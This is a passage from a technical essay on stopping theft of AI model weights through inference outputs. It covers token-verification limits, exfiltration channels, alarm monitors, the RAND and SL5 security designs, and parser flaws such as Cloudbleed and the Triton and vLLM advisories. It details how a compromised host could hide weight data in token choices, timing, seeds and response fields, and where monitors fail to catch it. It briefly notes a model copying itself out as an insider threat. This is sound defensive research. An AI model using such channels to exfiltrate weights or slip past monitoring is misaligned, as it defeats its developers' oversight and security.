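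For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the leak was less than 0.5 percent of what the tokens could otherwise carry, which would slow a thief by at least 200 times. Prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens made the results slightly worse. The experiment didn't include speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft its tokens. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, which would give a thief more tokens to choose from.

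The paper gives two false-positive rates for this result. In the abstract it is 10⁻², or one honest token in a hundred, and in the list of contributions it is 10⁻² percent, or one in ten thousand. At the higher rate, 99 percent of honest 500-token answers would contain a flagged token, compared with about 5 percent at the lower rate. The lower rate is more likely to be correct, because the caption of a related plot gives the axis in percent. Even at that rate, the example service would produce 100 false flags a second if it checked every answer.

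The headline claim is that, with "1000Gb" of traffic a day, verification increases the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about one day to over 200. As noted earlier, these figures are correct only if "Gb" means gigabytes. If it means gigabits, the theft would take eight days without verification and more than four years with it.

At 42 bits per answer, stealing the example service's model would take about 190 billion responses, or three years of the service's entire output. An accomplice who buys one percent of the traffic would need 300 years, or 30 years if a tenth of the model's size is enough. At RAND's upper figure of half a cent per thousand tokens, the full theft would cost about $480 million, more than the reported cost of training either GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra. A 256-bit encryption key, however, would fit in seven answers.

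### Which assumptions a gateway helps to meet

The bound covers only tokens. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the API server is the host's only interface to the world and that there are no side channels. An ordinary API server that forwards the host's message falls far short of this assumption. The `id` field alone can carry three times as much as the verified tokens, and the two-delay timing code twelve times as much. A rebuilding gateway with a fixed schedule leaves under 6 bits in these two channels combined. Verification makes the gateway's other precautions more important, because a channel that was small compared with the 8,483 bits in unverified tokens is large compared with the 42 bits that remain after verification.

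#### The logged response and the sent response

Verification is useless if the host can get an honest answer into the log while sending the customer a different one. Letting the API server write the log doesn't fully prevent this if the server stores and forwards the host's original bytes, because the verifier and the customer could parse those bytes differently, for example if the `text` field is repeated. A rebuilding gateway reads each token number once and uses it for both the log record and the outgoing message, so the two can't differ unless the gateway is faulty.

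The record should contain token IDs, because a verifier that had to tokenize the text again might get different tokens and report a false mismatch. It also has to include any hidden reasoning that the gateway removes, because later tokens depend on it.

Someone could still alter the log afterwards. Rinberg and colleagues suggest storing the records under a tree of hashes (short fingerprints that change whenever a record does) and having other systems keep copies of the hashes they have seen.

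Storing conversations for verification conflicts with the advice to keep them out of the gateway's logs. As a compromise, the gateway can decide at random, after each answer ends, whether to keep the conversation for verification or delete it immediately. The provider then stores perhaps one conversation in a hundred, briefly and on a separate machine, but investigators can't examine the others after an alarm.

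#### Pairing and randomness

Every response must belong to a request, which the gateway's own request numbers already ensure.

The random numbers also need protection. A host that could try a thousand seeds and keep the one whose honest answer contains the right data would pass every check while leaking about ten bits per answer. The paper's threat model lets the outside accomplice set the seed, but its detailed assumptions forbid any adversary from influencing it. A gateway should follow the stricter rule. It already sends the host the sampling settings, so it can also generate the seed, ignore any seed in the customer's request, and limit how often the host may restart an answer.

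#### What the gateway can't provide

The host must not be able to predict which answers the verifier will check, or it would put the stolen data in the others. The gateway can prevent such predictions by choosing at random after each answer is complete, provided the host never learns which answers were chosen.

The verification server needs its own protection because it holds another copy of the weights. An attacker who has broken into the host may well know how to break into a similar machine. Rinberg and colleagues suggest giving the server simpler code, a separate engineering team, or trusted hardware that can attest to what it runs. The server only needs to send verdicts, so a provider can block all its other outbound traffic. A gateway with a tiny schema would suit that link well.

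### Tests and criticism from 2026

Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might find prompts with more open positions. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, tested this on six models with prompts designed to make the output less predictable. The slowdown ranged from 146 to 254 times on ordinary prompts and fell to between 60 and 118 times on these. Qwen3-30B-A3B had the lowest slowdown on ordinary prompts, 146, although the original claim of over 200 was based on that model. The settings may explain part of that difference, since the original paper tried many and reported the best combinations.

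In the worst case, the Qwen model leaked 0.286 bits per token, or 143 bits per answer. At that rate, the example service's entire output could carry the terabyte out in 324 days, or a tenth of it in 32 days. The tests used only 150 prompts of each kind, but the accomplice in this threat model chooses the prompts, so a figure near 60 seems a safer basis for planning than 200. Kezins recommends a tolerance that adapts to how unpredictable the text is at each point.

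Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, who include one of the original paper's authors, examined when to raise an alarm. They first tried raising one at the first dangerous token. On each of their four models, this policy gave a false alarm in at least 98 percent of runs of 250 honest responses. It also missed every run of an attack in which the host didn't know the seed, because that host used only tokens near the top of the model's ranking, which count as suspicious at worst. Raising an alarm at any mismatch would be no better, since 41 to 87 percent of honest responses contained one.

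They propose a running tally instead. Suppose honest traffic shows that at most one response in ten contains a mismatch wider than a certain gap. The tally starts at 1, and the monitor multiplies it by a factor after each response. The most extreme factors it uses are 5.5 after a response with such a mismatch and 0.5 after one without. For an honest host, these factors average at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the tally does not grow on average. By a theorem of Jean Ville, the chance that it ever reaches 200 is then at most 1 in 200. The actual monitor averages seven tallies for different gaps. With an allowance for errors in the measured rates, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long the monitor runs.

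This monitor caught the same attack in every run, typically within 6 to 14 responses, and gave no false alarms. A host that knows the seed is harder to catch because it can limit itself to near-ties, where honest machines also disagree. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught such a host in every run at 0.026 bits per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose honest runs differ more, it never caught one within 250 responses, even at 0.030 bits per token. The host in the example service does its own sampling, so it knows the seed. At 0.030 bits per token, it would need about eight years of the service's output to leak a terabyte, but only 17 answers to leak a 256-bit key.

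The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the prompts resemble those in the calibration traffic, so a customer who sends unusual prompts could break it. The provider also has to calibrate the monitor when it knows the host is clean. In the attacks that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested, the accomplice needs log-probabilities to decode the data. A gateway that drops `logprobs` would defeat these versions, though a slower code that uses only the tokens would remain possible.

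A more radical approach is to have the host send far less. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), a small model drafts an answer, sends ten yes-or-no questions about it to a large model, and revises the draft using the ten bits that come back. If the small model ran outside the host, even a corrupted host could put no more than ten bits into an answer's content, without any verification. But on the harder benchmarks the method closed only 7 to 38 percent of the gap between the two models, so customers who pay for the large model would probably notice the difference. Some of the gain also came from the small model rechecking its own work. On a set of school mathematics problems that only the stronger models had solved, it corrected 23 percent of its mistakes with the large model's answers and 19 percent when it answered its own questions.

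## The SL5 draft standard and other designs for weight enclaves

The token checks of Rinberg and colleagues work only if data can leave the inference host by only one route and a trusted machine controls that route. RAND, an industry task force, NVIDIA and an independent inventor have also published designs for how data should leave a system that holds weights. These designs mostly limit how much data may leave or where it may go, and none of their rules for outgoing data requires a protocol break.

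### RAND's security levels

RAND introduced five security levels in 2024, each defined by the attackers a system can probably stop. Level 1 stops amateurs. Level 3 stops criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees, and level 4 stops most standard operations by leading state-backed groups. Level 5 is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the few most capable states, which RAND then considered out of reach. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about levels 1 and 2, but their views on the top levels ranged from thinking that level 3 measures would stop everyone to thinking that nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

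At level 3, a company can choose how people access the weights. It can offer the text interface described earlier, which returns only tokens or logits. It can let researchers run any code beside the weights but cap the server's output, for example at 400 kilobytes an hour. Or it can put the machines in a sealed room and let researchers extract what they like, as long as no storage device leaves the room.

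The text interface comes closest to a schema, but how fast data can leave through it depends heavily on whether it returns tokens or logits. RAND also proposes a rate limit for each account, and estimates that even at 100 tokens a second a thief would probably need months to take all the weights. At that rate and 17 bits per token, one account would actually need about 149 years to receive a terabyte. If each token came with two-byte logits for a vocabulary of 128,000, the same account could receive the terabyte in 11 hours.

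Limits per account also fail to restrain an attacker who controls the server, because the attacker could use every account's allowance at once. RAND's example allows a gigabyte a month for each of up to 50 researchers, so the attacker could send 100 gigabytes in two months. By RAND's discount, that is the effective size of a terabyte model. With a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour on the server as a whole, the same theft would take 28 years.

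At level 4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose machines at critical points and moves the output limit into hardware. Its list includes "specialized hardware for all external interfaces", which a gateway on a dedicated chip would seem to satisfy. The list also includes "output reconstruction", which refers to the added noise mentioned earlier, not to re-serialization.

At level 5, RAND would keep the weights on a completely isolated network, except for copies in production. For those copies, it recommends developing devices similar to a hardware security module, a hardened box that holds cryptographic keys and uses them on request without releasing them. Developers of such a device for weights would have to strictly define a valid response.

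### Weight Enclaves in the SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has begun to turn level 5 into detailed requirements. Its members include security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It also counts a model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat, but this version has no measures specific to that threat.

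The SL5 draft standard is written for a company close to automating its own AI research. Such a company would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so the draft can forbid all connections to outside networks. In a talk the year before, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) listed as an open problem whether inference could continue at all at level 5. The draft allows inference, but only for users inside the isolated network.

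That network, the SL5 Network, can span several sites. Within it are Weight Enclaves, which hold the machines with direct access to the weights. Suppose a researcher in a San Francisco office sends the model a question:

1. The researcher works in a shielded room on a terminal connected only to the SL5 Network.
2. The question travels to the data centre through at least two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers so that one supplier's flaw doesn't expose the link.
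3. It enters the Weight Enclave, where only tested and signed code may run. Even the company's own engineers can't open an interactive coding session there.
4. The model writes an answer, which leaves the enclave through a hardware device that limits outgoing bandwidth.
5. The answer returns to San Francisco over the encrypted link.

An enclave must fit in one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. If a company needs to move more data than the limit allows, for example to copy a model to another site, people carry it on encrypted physical media. These rules would seriously disrupt training spread across several data centres. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that such sites might exchange their training updates once a day by courier, though they call the idea speculative.

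### What the SL5 draft requires of outgoing data

The draft adds its own guidance to the NIST controls. Under SC-7(10), the control on exfiltration, it makes the physical bandwidth limit a hard cap that must hold even if nobody notices the theft and every other measure fails. Companies then add monitoring, including bandwidth accounting, traffic analysis and steganography detection.

The cap depends on the model being much larger than the outputs that need to leave. Thiergart and colleagues say that if it isn't, "alternative controls are required", but they don't name any. They also leave the size of the cap to be set according to the model and the threat.

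To stay under a low cap, a company can move systems that use a lot of data into the enclave or shrink the outputs before they leave. One suggestion is to remove thinking tokens, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. If a model writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning and a 1,000-token answer, this cuts the traffic by four-fifths. Another suggestion is to have the protected model write only a high-level plan for an experiment, which a weaker model outside the enclave carries out.

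To strip thinking tokens, some component inside the enclave has to parse each response and tell the reasoning from the answer. The draft doesn't require this component to be separate from the host. If the host does the stripping, a thief who controls it can replace the reasoning with pieces of the weights and send as much as the cap allows. A separate, trusted machine running the same program would do most of what a gateway does.

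The draft quotes NIST's optional techniques for SC-7(10), including format checks and header reassembly, but its own guidance doesn't require either. It also adopts three of the AC-4 controls on information flow, but applies them to incoming data, such as training data that might contain an attack. It does not adopt AC-4(24), which calls for parsing and regenerating data.

This omission is weak evidence that the task force sees no need for a gateway, because version 0.1 covers only measures that companies have to plan years ahead, such as shielded buildings and new chips. A company could probably add a gateway much later. Future versions will build on existing baselines for classified systems. A copy of the web edition, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), is marked as updated on 4 June but is still labelled version 0.1. Its page on SC-7(10), *Prevent Exfiltration*, has the same guidance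 as the March text, and the bandwidth thresholds are still undecided.

A gateway would have to comply with the draft's rules for AI accelerators, the chips that run the model. An accelerator must decrypt data only inside itself and encrypt it again before the host computer can access it. It would have to encrypt each answer for the gateway, which couldn't read an answer encrypted for the researcher's terminal. The gateway could then check every token, and the host's operating system could neither read nor alter the answer. An attacker would have to corrupt the code on the accelerator or combine permitted operations in a way that leaks data. Current chips can't prevent such combinations, according to Thiergart and colleagues.

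### NVIDIA's confidential virtual machines

A confidential virtual machine runs in memory that the processor protects from the owner of the physical computer. A model developer can use one to run its model in someone else's data centre without handing over the weights. NVIDIA's *Network and Service Integration* describes how to connect such a machine to the rest of a data centre.

To other systems, the virtual machine looks like an ordinary HTTPS service behind whatever gateway or load balancer the operator already has. The firewall accepts requests only from approved callers. It blocks general internet access but lets the machine connect to a service that verifies its software, a service that releases decryption keys, and optionally file storage or the developer's licensing and telemetry systems.

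These rules specify addresses, ports and encryption. NVIDIA allows other encrypted protocols in place of HTTPS if the controls on payload handling are equivalent, but the page has no rule for what a response may contain. Against a compromised host, these rules are as weak as the address list described earlier. The telemetry connection would also need its own schema, like the logs and crash reports discussed earlier.

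The comparison is a little unfair, because confidential computing mainly protects the virtual machine from its surroundings and does much less against an attacker who is already inside it.

### A release gate in an Internet-Draft

An Internet-Draft is a working document with no official standing that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. *Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) proposes a gate for information that reveals more about a model than ordinary answers do, such as logits, internal activations or the weights themselves. The protected system may compute this information, but it cannot leave until the gate has checked that this particular release is authorized.

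The proposal does not restrict ordinary answers or define a message format, so it would not limit what a host could hide in the output of a text-only chat service. The gate would affect log-probabilities, because each release would count toward a running total.

Das says the running total has to survive tampering, because an attacker might restore an old snapshot of the gate's software and start again from a lower count. A gateway that counts failures or bytes has the same weakness if it keeps the count in ordinary memory. Das also warns that a gate on one interface is useless if the same data can leave through another, such as a debugging port, a telemetry feed or direct access to memory. A software gateway can't close those exits by itself, so somebody has to remove them or protect them in hardware.

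| Design | Limit on volume | Rule for the content of an ordinary response |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, level 3 | about 1 percent of the weights a year, on one interface | tokens or logits only, on another interface |
| SL5 draft | physical cap, size left open | none, though it suggests removing thinking tokens |
| NVIDIA | none in its network rules | none beyond an encrypted protocol |
| Das | a running total for sensitive information | none |

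None of these designs includes an example of a laboratory that already runs a protocol-break gateway in front of its weights, but some laboratories may have one without disclosing it. RAND notes that companies can't responsibly publish everything about their defences, and at level 4 it tells them to treat details of their weight security as sensitive. In a 2025 talk, now more than a year old, Thiergart estimated from her own impressions that most frontier companies were finishing level 2 or reaching level 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4.

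### When a bandwidth cap is enough

A major advantage of a bandwidth cap is that it works without interpreting the data. Suppose the only cable out of an enclave is a serial line running at 9,600 bits a second. With the usual start and stop bits, it carries 960 bytes a second, or 83 megabytes a day, whatever software the attacker installs. Sending 100 gigabytes would take more than three years. The line also needs no parser that an attacker could exploit or schema that engineers would have to maintain.

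The line's byte limit also covers channels its designers did not anticipate. An unknown field, a crash report and a message hidden in the wording of an answer all count toward the same 83 megabytes. The limit does not cover timing, because the host can still vary the gaps between bytes. But the two-delay code described earlier conveys only about 62 extra bytes per 500-token answer, which is about 2 percent more if the enclave sends each answer as one complete JSON message of roughly 2,600 bytes.

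The cap also limits honest users. The serial line can carry about 32,000 such answers a day, which might be enough for a research group, but the example chat service sends that many in 16 seconds.

### What a gateway adds at higher volumes

A busy service has to set its cap on outgoing data high enough for its customers, and a thief can use all of that capacity. With a gateway, the provider can calculate the most that the host can send. For a 500-token answer, the maximum is about 1,060 bytes of token choices, and token checks can reduce it to about 42 bits.

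The table shows how long a thief would need to steal 100 gigabytes, the effective size of a terabyte model. The times apply if the cap exactly matches honest traffic, every answer has 500 tokens and carries stolen data, and the gateway works as intended.

| Answers per day | Cap alone | Cap and gateway | Cap, gateway and token checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (a small research team) | 53 years | 129 years | 26,000 years |
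| 200,000 (a large company's staff) | 6 months | 1.3 years | 260 years |
| 173 million (the example service) | 5 hours | 13 hours | 110 days |

If a provider wants the theft to take at least ten years, a cap alone is enough up to about 10,500 answers a day. Adding a gateway raises that limit to about 26,000, and adding token checks as well raises it to about 5 million. The advocates of a cap are therefore right about the small research team, for which a gateway would mostly add cost and another program to attack. A public service needs the gateway, chiefly because token checks depend on it. At the example service's volume, the theft would take well under ten years even with all three measures, so the provider also has to catch the thief.

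The gateway alone improves on the cap by a factor of only 2.5, partly because the cap in the table is based on a compact format. A real service streams its answers, and streamed JSON takes far more space. The example service sends its customers 25 megabytes a second when it streams in chunks of ten tokens. A cap set at that rate would let 100 gigabytes out in 67 minutes.

A provider can use a gateway to lower the cap itself. If the host sends only three-byte token numbers, the whole service needs 3 megabytes a second on the link between host and gateway. A hardware limit on that link would slow the theft to about nine hours, even if the attacker had broken into the gateway and could send any bytes. But the limit has to allow for the busiest hour. If peak traffic is three times the average, an attacker who uses the spare capacity the rest of the time can finish three times as fast. A second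 limit on the daily total would prevent this, as long as the attacker can't reset the count.

The SL5 draft's main use case could easily need more output than a protective cap would allow. Suppose 1,000 research agents work outside the enclave and each continuously receives 20 tokens a second from the model. That is equivalent to 3.5 million answers a day, and a cap high enough to allow it would protect 100 gigabytes of weights for only 11 days. If the protected model instead sent plans a hundredth as long and left the remaining work to weaker models, a correspondingly lower cap would by itself protect the weights for about three years.

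## Cloudflare's 2017 memory leak and other parser failures

All of these times assume that the gateway works as intended, and the main objection to a gateway is that it might not. Its parser reads bytes that an attacker may have written, and it has a connection to the outside, which the attacker lacks. If a malformed response let the host run code on the gateway, the schema and the token limit would no longer restrict what the attacker could send out. Only the cap on outgoing data would remain, which in the example service allows 100 gigabytes in about five hours.

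A parser flaw can also do damage without giving an attacker control of the machine. In 2017, Cloudflare's proxy sent strangers parts of its memory because it mishandled broken web pages.

### How Cloudflare's parser ran past the end of a page

Cloudflare's servers stand between websites and their visitors, and can rewrite pages, for instance to hide email addresses from programs that harvest them. On 18 February 2017, Tavis Ormandy of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, told the company that some pages contained other people's data. Cloudflare (2017) published a detailed account of the cause five days later.

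Cloudflare's engineers had written the parser with Ragel, a tool that turns the description of a format into C code. A C program can read past the end of the text it is processing unless its programmers prevent it. Suppose the last piece of a page is `<script type="`, an unfinished tag. Its 14 characters are at positions 0 to 13, so the parser should stop at position 14.

1. The parser reaches position 14 with the tag still open and jumps to its error-handling code.
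2. This code restarts the search for the rest of the tag. It should have moved back one position first, as the code for well-formed tags did, but the engineers had left that instruction out.
3. The restarted search moves forward one position, to 15, and tests whether its position equals 14.
4. The test fails, so the parser carries on through whatever comes next in memory and adds it to the page.

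Testing for "14 or more" would have stopped it. Ragel had generated the equality test, but Cloudflare blamed its own use of the tool.

The mistake had been in the parser for years without leaking anything. The web server used to mark the end of a page with an extra, empty piece, so the parser treated an unfinished tag as one that might continue and never reached the faulty code. Then Cloudflare began moving to a new parser. When both parsers handled the same page, the piece with the unfinished tag carried the end mark itself, and the old parser ran its faulty error-handling code. The engineers had spent hours checking the new parser for security problems, and it was fine. Gateway builders would do well to retest the whole gateway after every change, including the parts that nobody touched.

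The leak was possible from 22 September 2016 to 18 February 2017. Cloudflare's March follow-up, *Quantifying the Impact of "Cloudbleed"* (2017), estimated that the fault occurred 1,242,071 times. Just over half of these came in the last five days, after Cloudflare partly moved its email-hiding feature to the new parser. That change raised the number of websites that could trigger the leak from fewer than 180 to 6,457. Even then, only about one request in 3.3 million could leak memory.

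Cloudflare switched off the email feature 47 minutes after receiving the details, which stopped most of the leak. It took just under seven hours to deal with all three affected features, partly because one was so old that it had no off switch. Two days later, engineers added a bounds check to every place where the generated code read a character. Cloudflare turned the features back on the next day.

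Search engines had meanwhile stored copies of the affected pages, and Cloudflare got more than 80,000 of them removed. In a sample, Cloudflare found an average of 67.54 internal headers and 0.44 cookies per leak. A cookie can be enough to take over someone's login session. The sample contained no passwords, although the first report had warned that passwords might have leaked.

Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. This is fairly good evidence that no one did so in the last ten days, for which it had kept records of one percent of requests. For the earlier months, it had only hourly totals and crash logs, which might not have revealed a careful attacker.

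### Malformed pages and hostile hosts

The leak stopped once Cloudflare turned off the features that rewrote pages, so the case supports the objection. A proxy that rewrites responses needs more code than one that copies them. It also keeps many customers' data in the same memory as the outgoing page, so a read error can copy that data straight into the output. A protocol-break gateway has both weaknesses.

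The gateway's memory doesn't initially contain the weights, so a Cloudflare-style flaw would first expose customers' conversations. The weights would be at risk only if a compromised host put pieces of them into the gateway's memory, which is easy if the gateway accepts large messages. When a program discards a message, it usually marks the memory as free, and the bytes stay there until something overwrites them. The contents of a rejected `debug` field might therefore still be in memory beside the next customer's answer. The gateway should overwrite each buffer with zeros after use.

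The comparison with Cloudflare is also too optimistic because the pages that triggered its leak were broken by accident. If the example service leaked 4,000 bytes in one of every 3.3 million responses, it would leak about 52 times a day, and a one-terabyte model would take about 13,000 years to get out. A hostile host would look for the same flaw and trigger it in every response. At 2,000 responses a second, the whole model would get out in a day and a half.

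The gateway can make such flaws less likely by using a very small format. Cloudflare had to handle broken HTML, because visitors still want to see a page whose author forgot to close a tag, and about 0.06 percent of websites ended with tags broken in this way. The faulty code was meant to recover from an error, whereas a gateway can refuse the message and stop. With three-byte token numbers, the number of bytes to read is also known in advance, so the gateway never has to search for the end of anything. It is also realistic to try to prove mathematically that a parser for such a small format is correct.

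A memory-safe language gives further protection. In Rust or Go, for example, a program that tries to read element 15 of a 14-element list normally stops with an error, so the customer loses an answer but no stray memory leaves the machine. Cloudflare got much the same effect by adding bounds checks by hand. A host could still crash the gateway repeatedly, so operators should treat crashes as one of the grounds for removing a host.

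Memory safety does not prevent every leak of old data. A program can reuse a buffer, fill half of it and send all of it without ever going out of bounds. vLLM had a flaw of this kind, according to the security tracker of the Linux distribution NixOS. A routine that unpacked compressed weights on the GPU filled only part of its output, and the rest could still hold data from other users' requests. The routine was not written in a memory-safe language, but the same mistake is possible in one. Programs in safe languages also often call C libraries for speed, which reintroduces the risk of memory errors.

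### A parser without an outward connection

The best reply to the objection is to assume that the parser will fail and use privilege separation, which means dividing a program into parts and giving each part only the access it needs. Cloudflare's leak is a good test of this idea because the company was already doing some of it. Cloudflare kept the private keys that identified customers' websites in a separate process with its own memory, so it could quickly rule out that they had leaked. A key that encrypted traffic between Cloudflare's own machines did leak, because the process with the faulty parser had to use it.

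A gateway could have three parts:

- The receiver reads bytes from the host and passes on token numbers. It has no encryption keys, no access to customers' prompts and no outside connection.
- The writer checks that each number is in range, looks up the text and builds the outgoing message.
- The sender holds the keys for customers' connections and sends what the writer produced.

If a compromised host takes over the receiver, the attacker can send the writer any token numbers, but the host could already do that. The writer still enforces the limit of 8,483 bits per 500-token answer, and the fixed sending schedule also holds if the writer or the sender controls the timing. The attacker therefore gains very little by breaking into the parser, which seems to me a better answer to the objection than promising that the parser has no flaws.

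A receiver that serves several hosts would let one compromised host read or change the others' answers, so each host should have its own. If the three parts share an operating system, a flaw in it could let an attacker escape the receiver. Putting the receiver on a separate machine, like the catcher that Robbins describes, removes most of that risk. The writer still reads input from a part that an attacker may control, but that input is a list of small integers.

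### Duplicate keys and parser differentials

A parser can also fail without any memory error, as in the parser differentials described earlier. Suppose the host repeats a key:

```
{"text":"Canberra.","text":"Sydney."}
```

A filter that keeps the first value checks "Canberra.", approves the message and forwards the original bytes. If the customer's program keeps the last value, the customer reads "Sydney.", which no filter has checked. Neither program crashes, and each would pass its own tests.

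Improving the filter's checks on `text` would not help, because the filter is checking the wrong value. It would have to know how every customer's program treats repeated keys. A gateway that rebuilds the message avoids the problem even if it fails to reject the duplicate, because it then writes only the value it kept:

```
{"text":"Canberra."}
```

Disagreement can also help detect errors, whether between the redundant parsers suggested earlier or between two versions of the writer. The writer's output is canonical, so two correct versions from different teams must write the same bytes for the same token numbers. The provider can compare the two outputs without a parser and release a chunk only if they match. This would have a good chance of catching a Cloudflare-style leak, because the second version would be unlikely to add the same stray memory.

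The two versions should run in separate processes, because at Cloudflare, running a second parser in the same process triggered the flaw in the first. Even in separate processes, both versions could contain the same mistake if both teams misread the specification in the same way.

### Request smuggling

The most damaging parser differentials on the web are disagreements about where a message ends. HTTP/1.1, a still widely used version of the web's main protocol, sends messages one after another on a connection with no marker between them. The recipient works out each message's length, which can be stated in several ways. A proxy often sends many visitors' requests to a server over one shared connection. If the proxy and server calculate different lengths for a request, the server treats the leftover bytes as the start of the next request, which may belong to somebody else. This is called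 request smuggling, and it can let an attacker change what other visitors see or receive responses meant for them.

In *HTTP/1.1 must die*, a 2025 paper from the security company PortSwigger, Kettle says that years of patches had made the problem look solved without solving it. A researcher testing a single site accidentally found a flaw inside Cloudflare's network that had exposed more than 24 million websites to takeover. Cloudflare fixed it within hours. Akamai, another large network of this kind, took 65 days from Kettle's report to finish fixing a different flaw. At GitLab, a software company, Kettle and three collaborators received a video from someone else's confidential vulnerability report.

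The tests were authorized, and Kettle was arguing for retiring HTTP/1.1 behind proxies. But so many large companies were affected that it is hard to blame a few careless programmers. Kettle thinks strict validation or normalization by proxies would help, and says companies avoid it for fear of breaking old clients. Amazon, for example, chose not to fix one such weakness by default for this reason, though customers can turn on stricter settings.

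A weight gateway has much less of this problem on its host-facing side. The provider runs both machines and can change them together, so the gateway can refuse anything unusual without cutting off old software. It still has to get message boundaries right. If a host sent extra bytes after its answer and the gateway treated them as the start of the next answer, one customer would receive data meant for another. Fixed-size records labelled with the gateway's own request number prevent this mistake.

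#### Where rebuilding falls short

Rebuilding a message removes an ambiguity only if the new format is unambiguous. HTTP/2, the successor to HTTP/1.1, specifies every length in one way. Many proxies accept HTTP/2 from visitors but rewrite the requests as HTTP/1.1, which the server behind them can misread. Kettle considers this more dangerous than using HTTP/1.1 throughout, because it adds another length that can conflict with the others. A gateway should therefore send either HTTP/2, or HTTP/1.1 with a single length that it has calculated itself.

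Rebuilding also fails if the gateway does only part of it. Some proxies delete sensitive headers from responses and forward the rest. Kettle found that an unusual but valid request header could make a server reply with two blocks of headers, which often defeated the deletion. A response from Netlify, a web hosting company, then included 13 additional internal headers. Netlify said this was by design, but the same trick revealed hundreds of software versions that other operators had tried to hide. A gateway that writes its own headers has nothing to delete, so a second block from the host would only make it refuse the response.

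The writer can introduce a fault of its own if it doesn't escape text properly. Suppose the extracted text is:

```
Canberra.","debug":"q83v
```

A writer that pasted this between quotation marks would create a `debug` field that the gateway's schema forbids. A correct writer puts a backslash before each quotation mark in the string, so the whole string stays inside `text`.

Even a correct gateway leaves a small ambiguity in tool calls, because it passes their JSON arguments on as plain text. If the arguments repeat a key, the customer's safety check and the customer's tool may read different values. A compromised host could use this against the customer, but it doesn't help a thief steal weights faster, because the token limit still applies.

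### Flaws in NVIDIA Triton and vLLM

Recent advisories for inference servers show how often the objection's premise comes true in neighbouring software. Triton is NVIDIA's program for serving models. In August 2025, NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) listed flaws of several classes, including:

- reads beyond the end of a buffer, which could disclose information;
- integer overflows and excessive memory requests, which could crash the server;
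- writes beyond the end of a buffer and stack overflows, which could let an attacker run code.

Specially crafted HTTP requests could trigger one of the stack overflows. The UAE Cyber Security Council listed it with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. The following month, NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) for September reported a memory-corruption flaw involving the memory that Triton shares with its Python component. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) shows that NVIDIA was still issuing security fixes for Triton a year later.

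vLLM has had similar trouble. Some versions let customers send a prompt as embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model computes from text. According to OSV's *GHSA-mrw7-hf4f-83pf* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, vLLM loaded this data without sufficient checks. A customer could corrupt the server's memory, crash it and possibly run code on it. The first repair only turned the feature off by default, as OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) explains, so operators who turned it back on could still have their servers crashed.

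A customer could exploit several of these flaws just by sending a request, which supports the assumption that a host may be compromised. The flaws are also a reason to be cautious about building a gateway from an inference server's own code. Reusing vLLM's text-handling server would save a lot of work, but the gateway would then include its HTTP and error-handling code.

A gateway in front of the host would have blocked some of these attacks on the way in. If the gateway converts each prompt to token numbers itself, a customer can't send embeddings or a crafted HTTP request to the host. A service that accepts images has to let more complicated data through, or decode the images on a separate machine first.

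### Error messages that reveal internal details

Several of these flaws involved free text in error messages. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that a Triton error message could include the full name of an internal shared memory region. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes this name as the first critical step in a series that ended with control of the server. Wiz reported the flaws on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released a patch on 4 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server*. Another team demonstrated a flaw at the hacking contest Pwn2Own that also began with a Triton error message, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server SharedMemoryManager Error Message Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025). Combined with other flaws, it could give an attacker full control.

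When a customer sent an invalid image, vLLM returned an error that contained a memory address. Operating systems load programs at random addresses so that an attacker who can corrupt memory doesn't know where to aim. According to MITRE's *vLLM leaks a heap address when PIL throws an error* (2026), the leak cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about 8. If every wrong guess crashed the server and a restart took a minute, 8 guesses would take 8 minutes and 4 billion would take more than 7,000 years. An attacker who combined the leak with a second flaw, in an image decoder, could run code on the server. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation when the vLLM flaw became public in February 2026.

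The vLLM project responded with a function that removes memory addresses from error messages. In June, OSV's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026) disclosed that several parts of the program sent error text to customers without calling this function, so the same address could still leak. NVD's *CVE-2026-73555 Detail* reports that the function didn't remove file paths, so a malformed request could reveal the server's username, directory names and Python version.

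The June flaw has a severity score of 5.3 and the February flaw 9.8, although both leaked the same kind of address. The higher score apparently includes the attack that the address makes possible. A provider that dismisses leaky error messages as minor may be considering only the lower score.

The gateway's fixed error text would have kept the shared-memory name, the address and the file paths from customers without having to recognize them. Every response has to pass through the gateway, so no programmer has to remember to call a cleaning function. Customers lose some help, because "invalid request" doesn't explain which image failed. The gateway can restore some of that help by choosing from a short list of prepared messages when its own checks reject a request.

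The gateway's own errors need the same treatment. If its parser fails, the error text may contain memory addresses or pieces of the host's message. The gateway should instead send the customer the prepared text and a random reference number it generates, which the support team can use to find the details in an internal log.

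## Formally verified parsers and serializers

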